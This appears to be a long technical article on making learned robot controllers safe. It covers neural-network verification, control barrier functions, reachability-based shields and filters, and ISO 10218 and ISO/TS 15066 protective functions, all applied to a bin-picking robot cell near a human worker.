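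Training can make verification much easier. The mobile robot had two controllers of the same size, both trained by trial and error to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The developers trained the first on single states and the second on sets of states, so that small uncertainties would have less effect on its output. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Developers may therefore gain more by planning for verification from the start than by waiting for better tools.

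### The distance to current robot policies

The drone's controller has about 9,300 parameters, while small vision-language-action models have a few hundred million and the largest robot policies have billions. Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to analyze, though, because α,β-CROWN handled VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

VGG-16 was manageable because each property concerned a single decision about one photograph, with slight changes to some or all of its pixels. The network also consists of simple operations that verifiers bound well. Most vision-language-action models use transformers, which multiply computed quantities by one another, and straight-line bounds fit these products less tightly. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. Those problems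 allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.

Reachable states are harder to compute for a diffusion or flow-matching policy because it runs its network several times for every chunk of actions. The physical state also adds difficulty. A six-axis arm alone has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, which matches the largest system in the closed-loop contest. Every loose bracket in the bin adds another 12 for its position, orientation and motion. Nobody has come close to a closed-loop proof for a complete policy of this kind.

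### Sending the decision through a small network

Engineers can avoid verifying the large network if a small one makes the final choice. Corsi, Kim and Fox built such a system, FEARL, in June 2026 (*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*). A large controller receives the camera image and the instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, that summarises what the robot should be doing. A small safety module uses this list and readings from simple sensors, such as a laser scanner, to choose the action.

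The safety module has two layers of 32 units. In the version built around SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with a backbone of about 256 million parameters, the module has only about 2,000. Corsi and colleagues verify the module alone. Each property has the form

if the sensor readings *s* lie in a region *R*, the module does not choose an unsafe action, for every possible list *z* from the large controller.

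The last condition is the important one because the verifier checks the property for every *z* in its box. The property therefore holds even if the large controller misclassifies a person as a doorway. It also still holds after an update to the large controller, provided the small module and the range of *z* stay the same.

In the indoor task, a wheeled robot drives to a coloured area named in the instruction. It can turn left, turn right or go forward, and its scanner measures distance along 11 rays spread over the half-circle ahead. Five rules forbid certain actions near obstacles. For example, the module must not choose "forward" if the distance along each of the three middle rays is 20 centimetres or less. Corsi and colleagues also tested a simple two-dimensional game and a four-legged robot outdoors, where the rules forbid moving outward near the edge of the area.

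The verifier divides the module's possible inputs into a certified region and a remainder. For inputs in the remainder, a runtime check replaces forbidden actions. The table compares success and rule violations with and without that check.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Computing time | Success, without → with | Violations, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional game | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
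| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which fits three of the tasks. However, the SmolVLA version lost 12 percentage points even though the check changed only about 1% of its actions.

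With the safety check on, a real robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 trials (61%) and never collided. With the check off, it reached the goal at the same rate but collided in 28% of trials. The large controller in this experiment processed only the written instruction, so the trials tested the safety module on real hardware, but not a vision-language-action model.

"Certified" here means that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule, because the verifier relies partly on sampling. In the indoor task, the rules apply only when two or three neighbouring rays all read 20 centimetres or less, which is about 1% of all possible combinations of readings. If the 0.5% refers to the whole certified region, as the definitions imply, the SmolVLA version could break a rule in nearly half of the inputs where one applies and still meet the guarantee. The simulated robots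 did far better than that in the test runs, but the guarantee alone does not show this.

The proof also covers only single actions, not the robot's path. A forward step covers at most about six centimetres, so a 20-centimetre threshold leaves some room in front of a wall, but it may not leave enough when a person is walking towards the robot. If obstacles are close on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no "stop" action.

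The method proves nothing about the large controller itself, which may send the robot to the wrong area. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't cover hazards that only the camera can reveal, such as a glass too near the edge of a table. In the bin-picking cell, a similar module could receive the joint angles and the worker's distance. A verifier might show that this module never commands a high speed near the worker, but the arm could still put the weak bracket in the tray for strong ones.

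### Conditions attached to a proof

The first obstacle for networks that work directly from camera images is that nobody can write down the set of images that matter. Verifiers therefore use small boxes around particular images. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the boxes cover camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A shift of two centimetres, 2,000 times as far, made a real arm fail at folding towels.

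One way around this is to add a second network that generates the controller's images. In one benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces the picture the controller sees. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on dry brackets may never produce the glare on an oily one.

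The equations of motion can also be wrong. Sasaki and colleagues include a pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its specification. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model controllers that react continuously, and the same controller fails when modeled that way. An engineer who chose the wrong timing model would get the wrong result even if the mathematics were correct. In the drone-stability benchmark from the single-network contest, a small trained network replaces the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation of a drone.

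Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a disturbance *w* to the equations and requiring the proof to hold for every *w* in a set *W*. If they don't know how heavy a bracket is, *W* can include the effect of any mass up to two kilograms. The proof would then not cover a three-kilogram bracket, and enlarging *W* to include it would make the computed sets grow faster.

Finally, the verifier checks only the property it is given. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists the limited range of properties that engineers can express as a current challenge, alongside the size of the networks. Even a property that is easy to express may miss an obvious case. FEARL's indoor rule against driving forward applies when all three middle rays detect something within 20 centimetres. At that distance the three rays span about 12 centimetres, so a table leg five centimetres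 thick, straight ahead, would block only the middle one, and none of the five rules would forbid the robot to drive into it.

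## Keeping the robot inside a safe set

FEARL's rule against driving forward within 20 centimetres of an obstacle helps only if the robot can still stop in that distance. A robot that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and 40 centimetres to stop from 2 metres per second. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action can break no rule now and still take the robot into a state where an accident is unavoidable.

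Engineers can keep the robot in states from which it can always stop or turn away. They don't have to predict what the policy will do, because a component called a safety filter can check each action just before the robot carries it out and change any that would lead out of these safe states.

### A margin that includes the stopping distance

A set of states is invariant if a controller can keep the robot inside it for ever once it is there. In symbols, a set *C* is invariant if for every state *s* in *C* there is an allowed command *u* with

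*f*(*s*, *u*) ∈ *C*,

where *f* again stands for the equations of motion. The set of all states in which the gripper isn't touching anything is not invariant. A gripper that is one centimetre from a post and moving at full speed is about to leave that set, whatever the controller does. The set of all collision-free states in which the arm stands still is invariant, but an arm confined to it could never do any work. Engineers want a set between these two, and as large as possible.

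They usually describe it with a function *h* that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Write ḣ for the rate at which *h* changes. The filter allows only commands for which

ḣ ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far inside the set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The condition implies that

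*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) e^(−γ*t*),

so a robot that starts inside the set never leaves it. If the robot has a command that satisfies the condition in every state of the set, *h* is a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the central theorem, which is that the existence of such a function makes the set invariant.

Suppose the bin-picking arm moves towards a fixed post at speed *v*. The distance to the post is *d*, and the arm can brake at no more than *a*. It needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so a natural choice is

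*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*),

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If the arm brakes at *u*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *u*, which gives

ḣ = −*v* + *vu*/*a*.

Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives the least braking that the filter accepts:

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − γ*h*/*v*).

With *a* = 5 m/s², *d* = 0.5 m, *v* = 1 m/s and γ = 2, the margin *h* is 0.4 m and the filter requires braking of at least 1 m/s². The table gives the minimum braking at other distances for the same speed.

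| Distance to the post | Margin *h* | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.7 m | None; the arm may speed up by as much as 2 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 m | None, but the arm may not speed up |
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 1 m/s² |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 3 m/s² |
| 0.1 m | 0 | 5 m/s², which is full braking |

If the policy already brakes harder than this, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. For an arm with several joints, "nearest" means the command that minimises

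‖*u* − *u*_policy‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −γ*h*,

which is the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses. As with the speed limiter, developers can retrain the policy without changing the filter.

The constant γ sets how early the filter intervenes. At γ = 10, the filter would not slow an arm moving at a steady 1 m/s until it was 20 centimetres from the post, and the arm would then have to brake much harder. At γ = 2, braking starts at 60 centimetres. If the policy keeps commanding constant speed, the deceleration then peaks at only about 1.3 m/s², which leaves most of the braking capacity unused.

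The stopping distance has to be part of *h*. If engineers set *h* = *d*, then ḣ = −*v*, which doesn't contain the braking command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a filter can't enforce the condition in such a case, because no command immediately affects it.

People move, unlike posts. If someone may approach at up to *w* while the arm is stopping, the margin becomes

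*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) − *wv*/*a*.

For a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and the same arm half a metre away, *h* drops from 0.4 to 0.08 m, and the minimum acceptable braking rises from 1 to about 4.7 m/s².

### Other ways to build the set

Nobody has a general method for finding *h*. The formula for the post was easy to find because it involves only one distance and one speed. Finding *h* for an arm is harder because the arm has six coupled joints and any part of it may hit something.

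Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves the problem in principle. It treats control as a game in which one player chooses the robot's commands and the other chooses the disturbances, such as a person's movements. A computer works out each state's value, which is the smallest safety margin that will occur if both play as well as they can. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe. In the braking example, the best play is full braking and the margin is smallest when the arm stops, so the value is exactly *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). A filter can leave the policy alone while the value is positive. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how the filter hands over to a safety controller at the boundary, where the value is zero.

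The difficulty is the amount of computation. A standard solver stores the value at every point on a grid. A six-axis arm has 12 state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10²⁴ points in total. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that instead train a neural network to approximate the result, including one tested with 16 state variables. These methods give no formal guarantee, because the network may be wrong for some states.

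A predictive safety filter needs only a small set that engineers already know to be safe, such as standstill away from obstacles, and a way to get there, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set. At every step, the filter checks whether the robot could still reach that small set after carrying out the policy's command. In one version, called model predictive shielding, it does this by simulating a fixed backup manoeuvre. The robot carries out the policy's command if the simulated manoeuvre succeeds, and the backup manoeuvre otherwise. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies a predictive filter to racing, where the command can come from any control algorithm.

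Engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the backup manoeuvre always works, because the filter checks it at each step. But Lunardi and colleagues note that long simulations can take too much time, and that a policy with no information about safety may trigger the backup often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods by the set of states in which each does not override the policy. That set is a useful measure of how much each method will slow production.

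In reinforcement learning, researchers usually call the filter a shield. A shield also protects people and equipment during training, when the policy tries actions at random. Early shields worked in video games and grid worlds, where a program can check each of the few possible moves and block the unsafe ones. An arm's commands are continuous, so shields for arms mostly rely on stopping plans too.

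| Method | What engineers must know | Work before use | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and braking limits | Find *h* and prove that an acceptable command always exists | Measure the state and solve a small optimisation problem |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and limits on commands and disturbances | Compute the value for every state | Look up the value |
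| Predictive safety filter | Equations of motion and one small safe set | Design a way back to that set | Simulate or optimise a path to it |
| Shield based on reachable sets | Braking limits, people's top speed, and sensor and motor errors | Design a stopping manoeuvre | Bound where the arm and the person could be until the arm stops |

### Stopping plans for arms near people

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield for a simulated six-joint arm on a workbench. A learned policy chose a new target position for the joints five times a second. The shield ran 250 times a second and always kept a verified stopping plan ready.

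The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. At each step, the shield takes the next four milliseconds of the policy's planned motion and adds a complete stop at the end. It then computes the space the arm will sweep through before it stops, and the space the person could occupy in that time if no part of the body moves faster than two metres per second. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the four milliseconds and keeps the new stop as its stopping plan. If they do overlap, the arm follows the stopping plan from the previous step. That plan is still safe because the earlier check allowed for every movement the person could have made since, so by induction the arm always has a safe stop available.

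A joint moving at the simulation's top speed, two radians per second, takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop. A person's hand moving at two metres per second covers about 45 centimetres in that time, so the arm has to start braking well before anyone touches it.

Thumm and Althoff took the person's movements from recordings of someone walking up to a table and working with a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, a policy trained the same way hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, the moving arm never hit the person, and both policies reached about 65% of their targets. In 10% of the shielded episodes, the person walked into the arm while it was standing still, but the guarantee covers only collisions with a moving arm. Most other failures occurred because the person blocked the target.

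In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path. The unshielded policy never learned to get past the person and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. The shielded policy learned to go around, probably because collisions no longer ended its attempts early. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the same shield to other kinds of robot.

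A shield that always stops the robot before contact makes close work slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a shield, SARA, that lets the arm touch people as long as it carries too little energy to injure them. For a tool with a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the person's hand can move away, but only 0.02 joules if the arm could trap it against the table. The arm in the tests behaved like a mass of about 4.3 kilograms at the point of contact, so by *E* = ½*mv*² these limits correspond to speeds of about 42 and 10 centimetres per second.

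The bin-picking cell's speed limiter can work perfectly and still permit an injury if the brackets have sharp edges. At 250 millimetres per second, the same arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for a sharp edge and a trapped hand.

To measure how much the safety methods reduce production, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five manual tasks at the bench, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws. They then simulated an arm repeating a pick-and-place motion around each person. The table shows how much of the motion the arm completed under each method with a blunt tool, compared with an arm running without a safety method for the same time.

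| Protection | Share of motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 250 mm/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| SARA, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA | 92.6% |

On a real arm made by Schunk, SARA completed 93.7% and the shield that stops before contact completed 55.9%. Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device that imitates a trapped body part. They ran five collisions for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand for these tests, so the results support the energy calculation but not the tracking of people.

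The guarantee holds only if the system measures the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, and nobody deliberately pushes into the arm. The laboratory used motion tracking. Thumm and colleagues say a laser scanner would also work, but the bin-picking cell's scanner measures only how close the worker is. The shield would therefore have to allow for every hand position consistent with that distance, and would slow the arm more often.

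### Filters and learned policies

The arm in the SARA tests followed a fixed motion. A policy trained on demonstrations is harder to filter, because a filter that pushes the gripper ten centimetres to the side to avoid a collision may create a scene that appears in none of the demonstrations.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, reduced this problem by changing only the arm's speed. Their filter computes the path set by the next few actions and slows or stops the arm along it. They also gave the policy images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the arm does not by itself produce an unfamiliar observation.

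They tested the filter on a real Franka arm, with 30 runs for each task and policy. The arm had three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached for others on the same table, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. They measured the last task with a printed face and used a real person only for a demonstration. Without the filter, the arm broke a safety limit in every run and was in an unsafe state 56% of the time. They recorded no violations with the filter, and the average success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it.

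A filter based on a control barrier function finished the sorting task in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for the filter that only brakes. It did worse because it often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover. On three simulated tasks, its average success rate was 4%, compared with 69% for the braking filter.

Braking on the path works well when the obstacle is a hand that will soon move away. But if someone leaves a toolbox between the bin and the tray, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there.

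In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied that case. They placed an obstacle in the way of a Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, controlled the arm, and a barrier-function filter could steer the gripper around the obstacle. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations, but the kind of demonstration varied. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

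| Policy and task | No filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 0 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The unfiltered arm collided in every run when trained on ordinary demonstrations, while the filtered arm had no collisions in 240 runs. The filter prevented the collisions, but the training data largely determined whether the arm could still do its job. Demonstrations along curved or sideways paths helped a great deal, even though none included an obstacle in the arm's way.

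Varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the two improved versions of π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 50% and 35% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

### Safe sets learned from data

A neural network can also represent the safe set. Lunardi and colleagues trained one for Unitree's Z1, a small six-joint arm. Given the arm's pose and direction of motion, the network outputs the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in 45 control steps without hitting an obstacle or a joint limit. An optimiser produced the training examples by searching for this speed directly. Preparing 600,000 examples for four moving joints took about ten hours on a 32-core computer, and 1.2 million examples for five joints took 72 hours.

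A conventional planner then used the learned set. At each step it planned a short stretch of motion, and at least one state in the plan had to lie in the set. As the arm approached that state, the planner looked for a new plan with a later state in the set. If it didn't find one in time, the arm followed an emergency path to standstill. As a precaution, the planner allowed only part of the speed the network predicted.

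In 400 simulated runs, the arm had to reach a point close to a ball and the floor. A planner without a safe set failed in almost 70% of runs when it looked only 15 steps ahead. One that always planned to end at standstill never failed, but its tracking cost, which combines distance from the target with control effort, was always more than 30% above the best the researchers could find. One of the researchers' planners that used the learned set failed in fewer than 2% of runs when it cut the predicted speed by more than 30%, and its cost was about 18% above the best. With a smaller cut, the cost fell to about 15% above the best, but more runs failed.

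The learned set was not truly invariant. Lunardi and colleagues tested 100,000 states near its boundary and, for 0.91% of them, found no way to stay inside the set. They therefore looked for weaker conditions that would still keep the robot safe. One requires that an arm that can reach the set in a certain number of steps can also reach it by some longer route, so that the planner always has a way to continue. Only 0.02% of the tested states violated this condition. The researchers prove that one of their planners stays safe if no state violates it, but they can't show that this is true of a set that a network has learned.

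They also corrected an error in their 2024 proof, which relied on a condition that was too weak because the planner may keep changing which future state it aims for. An assessor who relies on a theorem when accepting a filter should therefore have someone check the proof as well as the code.

The real Z1 arm followed a box at a distance of 15 centimetres while a person holding the box led the arm towards obstacles. The arm violated no limits, but the planner used its own predictions instead of measured positions because of high friction in the joints, and 8% of its cycles took longer than the 10 milliseconds available. The experiment shows the method can run on a real arm, but it is weak evidence of safety around a person.

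### Wrong models and late measurements

Every filter depends on a model of the robot. Suppose a heavy bracket reduces the arm's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², but the filter still assumes 5. A post comes into view 10 centimetres ahead of the arm, which is moving at 1 m/s. The filter calculates that the arm can just stop in time, but the arm actually needs 12.5 centimetres and hits the post at about 45 centimetres per second.

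Small errors need not be disastrous. If disturbances make *h* fall faster than the filter expects by at most δ, then

ḣ ≥ −γ*h* − δ,

and *h* never drops below −δ/γ. An error of two centimetres per second with γ = 2 costs at most one centimetre. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which a slightly larger set remains invariant. Engineers can then move the boundary inwards by the same amount.

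This works only if the robot can respond more strongly outside the set than on its boundary. The braking formula already requires full braking at *h* = 0, so an arm that has drifted outside would need more braking than it can produce. Using a lower braking limit in the calculation than the arm's real one solves this, for example 4 m/s² when the arm can manage 5 m/s² under its heaviest load.

Lunardi and colleagues tested the effect of model errors by randomly changing the masses and other inertial properties of the simulated arm. Most planners failed more often as the errors grew. Wider gaps around obstacles and joint limits reduced the failures but again made the motion less efficient.

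Delay has a similar effect to a shorter distance. In the example with the walking person, the arm and the person close in on each other at 2.6 metres per second. If the measurement is 50 milliseconds old, the real gap may be 13 centimetres smaller than the measured one. That would turn the 8-centimetre margin into a 5-centimetre shortfall, and the arm would no longer be guaranteed to stop in time. Thumm and colleagues include the delay when they compute where the person could be. The motors also take time to respond, so the shield in *CarryOn* (2026) predicts the gripper's real motion from its recent movements, not from the commands alone.

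### Conflicting limits and learned perception

A filter may have to satisfy several conditions at once, and there may be no command that satisfies them all. Suppose a worker stands in front of the arm while a second arm approaches from behind. Moving forward endangers the worker, and stopping leads to a collision with the second arm. Each condition has its own invariant set, but the states in both sets need not form an invariant set. Engineers have to build one invariant set for all the conditions, for instance by requiring the second arm, too, to keep enough distance to stop.

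If they haven't done this, the optimisation will have no solution at some moment, and someone must have decided in advance what happens then. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) falls back on an emergency stop, which is sensible in most cells but doesn't protect against the second arm.

A more serious objection is that many filters for vision-language-action models are partly learned themselves. Huang and colleagues used a neural network to find the obstacle in the camera image, then enclosed it in an ellipsoid. Their filter mathematically guarantees that an ellipsoid around the gripper won't touch the one around the obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle, or the ellipsoid is drawn around its shadow, the filter will protect the wrong region. Their filter also covers only the gripper. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026)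 covers more of the arm, so that the forearm doesn't knock over a glass while the hand reaches for a dish. However, it needs a vision-language model to name the hazard first.

In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer a learned approximation of their safety filter for computers that are too slow to run the exact one. They state that the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

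The objection matters little for crushed fingers in the bin-picking cell, because the laser scanner and joint sensors give the filter all the data it needs. It matters more for hazards such as the sharp edge, which the scanner can't detect.

### A robot that freezes

A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. Suppose the tray is directly behind a post and the policy commands the gripper to move straight towards the tray. At the edge of the safe set, the filter blocks any motion towards the post, so the allowed command nearest to "straight ahead" is to stand still. The image stays the same, so the policy may well repeat its command, leaving the arm stuck.

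The robot can get stuck like this even when the safety filter is programmed correctly, because the filter makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the robot safe, without checking whether the task can still succeed. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with cases where the robot circles forever or moves further and further away.

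Engineers can add a planner that chooses a route round the obstacle, or train the policy on detours as Huang and colleagues did. Training with the filter on also helps, as it did for the arm that learned to go round the person at the table. If the worker's body blocks the only route to the tray, the arm has to wait. The worker may think it has jammed and reach in to free the bracket, so the cell should have a light or display that shows whether the arm is waiting or stopped.

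## Certified protective functions around an uncertified controller

When engineers in industry can't predict a controller, they usually leave it out of the safety function. They assume that it may command any motion at any time, and use conventional, certified functions to limit the arm's speed, space and force. "Certified" means that an assessor has checked a function's design and failure rate against a standard. A worker who reaches into the bin while the arm is waiting therefore relies on the laser scanner and the protective stop, whether or not the policy has learned to keep away from hands. A safety filter built on a control barrier function may interrupt the work less, but it would need the same kind of assessment before a factory could rely on it.

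### Safety functions and their default levels

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition required PL d for practically all safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition lists almost every safety function that a robot application might need and gives each a default level, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. A designer can adopt the default or justify a different level with a more thorough risk assessment.

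| Function | Must the robot application have it? | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Yes | Ends the hazardous motion that a scanner, light curtain or similar device guards against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Emergency stop | Yes | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Reduced speed | Yes | Keeps the arm at or below a set speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |
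| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four because it is only a supplement. Someone has to notice the danger and press the button, while a protective stop works automatically. The standard also has a separate class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and these usually need only PL b.

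Engineers can calculate how reliable these functions are without knowing how the robot chooses its motions. A protective function needs a device that detects the person or the button press, a safety controller that evaluates the signal, and a part that stops the machine. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an emergency-stop circuit from Siemens, their employer. Its dangerous failures per hour add up to

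0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 15,000 years of continuous operation, which is good enough for PL e. The last number belongs to two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power to the motors. Retraining the policy doesn't change this sum.

### Keeping people at a distance

A reliable stop comes too late if the person is already too close, so speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before anyone can touch it. Thumm and colleagues note that factories usually do this with a light curtain around the arm's workspace. The robot stops when someone breaks a beam. A system that continuously measures the person's position can also let the arm resume once the person has moved away.

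The required distance comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of ISO 10218. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula as

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

*S*ₕ is how far the person can move before the arm stops. *S*ᵣ is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and *S*ₛ is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for a hand or foot that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

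Suppose the bin-picking arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. If nobody measures the person's speed, the formula uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm, before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
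| Arm, while braking | measured | 0.15 m |
| Margins (*C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ) | chosen for the sensors | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. If the arm moved at a quarter of the speed, with the same braking force, it would stop sooner and the distance would fall to about 51 centimetres. A cell can therefore let the arm work fast while the worker is far away and slow it as the worker approaches.

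Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required separation between person and robot. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the calculation has to use worst-case computing times and allow for hardware faults. If a person detector usually takes 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 150, the calculation has to use 150.

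The stopping figures need the same care. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 24 centimetres for a UR10e arm, leaving out the margins for the person's position. It assumes the arm moves at 5 metres per second and stops within 100 milliseconds and 5 centimetres. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from that speed in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres rather than 5, which would bring the total to about 44 centimetres.

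A learned policy makes the stopping distance harder to measure, although the policy doesn't appear in the formula. In a conventional cell, engineers can measure how the arm stops along its programmed path. A learned policy might fully extend the arm with the heaviest bracket in the gripper, so the 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres have to hold for every pose and load that the cell permits.

### Limiting the force of contact

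Like the SARA shield, power and force limiting allows the arm to touch people but not to hurt them. The permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape and on tables of tolerable force and pressure, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains. Under ISO 10218, contact is transient if the body part can move away and quasi-static if the arm traps it.

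Force limits matter most for broad contact, for example with a padded forearm, and pressure limits for contact with edges. Suppose the arm presses on a hand with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. The pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre if the force is spread over ten square centimetres of padding, but 500 if a bracket's edge touches the hand over only a fifth of a square centimetre. The policy determines how the bracket sits in the gripper, so engineers have to base the speed limit on the worst edge the bracket could expose.

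*Safe physical HRI*, a 2019 article on combining separation monitoring with force limiting, shows why a robot cell might need both. The arm in the article took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's movement alone required 85 centimetres of separation. At a small bench, keeping that distance would mean stopping the arm much of the time. If the arm slows enough to meet the force and pressure limits, it can keep working when someone comes closer.

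### Where the learned part may sit

Under this approach, how much learning a machine may contain depends on what the learned part can affect. Mattiuzzo and colleagues, of the German occupational-safety bodies KAN and BAuA, sort machines into four cases in a 2021 article.

| Case | Can learned decisions affect safety? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No, the control system's design rules it out | A robot learns how to load pallets, within fixed limits on size and weight |
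| 1 | Yes, but proven methods can assess the decisions | A decision tree detects faulty sensors on a die-casting plant and stops it |
| 2a | Proven methods can't assess the decisions, but the machine's design keeps the risk acceptable | A driverless vehicle learns its routes, while conventional sensors and speed control prevent collisions |
| 2b | Proven methods can't assess the decisions, and the design can't keep the risk acceptable | The same vehicle also learns how to adjust its speed to avoid collisions, and goes on learning in use |

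The palletising robot handles parts of randomly varying size, but nobody needs to predict how it will stack them, because the machine enforces the limits on the finished load whatever the robot learns. The two driverless vehicles share an area with people and improve their navigation through learning. They differ only in the component that slows the vehicle down near a person. In case 2a, a programmer wrote the rule for this, whereas in case 2b a network that nobody can interpret learned it, so the risk assessor has no accepted way to say how often it will fail.

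The bin-picking cell fits case 2a, because the policy may move the arm towards the worker but the scanner and protective stop are conventional. The neural network that slows the arms in Kim and colleagues' motor-production cell would fall under case 2b if people there depended on it alone.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues concluded that case 2b was incompatible with the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, the European law in force when they wrote. They add in a footnote that their references to the Directive also express what they hoped for from its successor, the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation was then only a proposal, so their conclusion does not interpret the version that legislators later adopted.

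They also didn't object to learning itself, and wrote that the second vehicle could pass if developers had a recognised method for building the learned speed control, assessors could check its reliability, and the control reached the required PL or SIL. Someone would also have to check after each round of learning that the vehicle still kept within the limits in the risk assessment.

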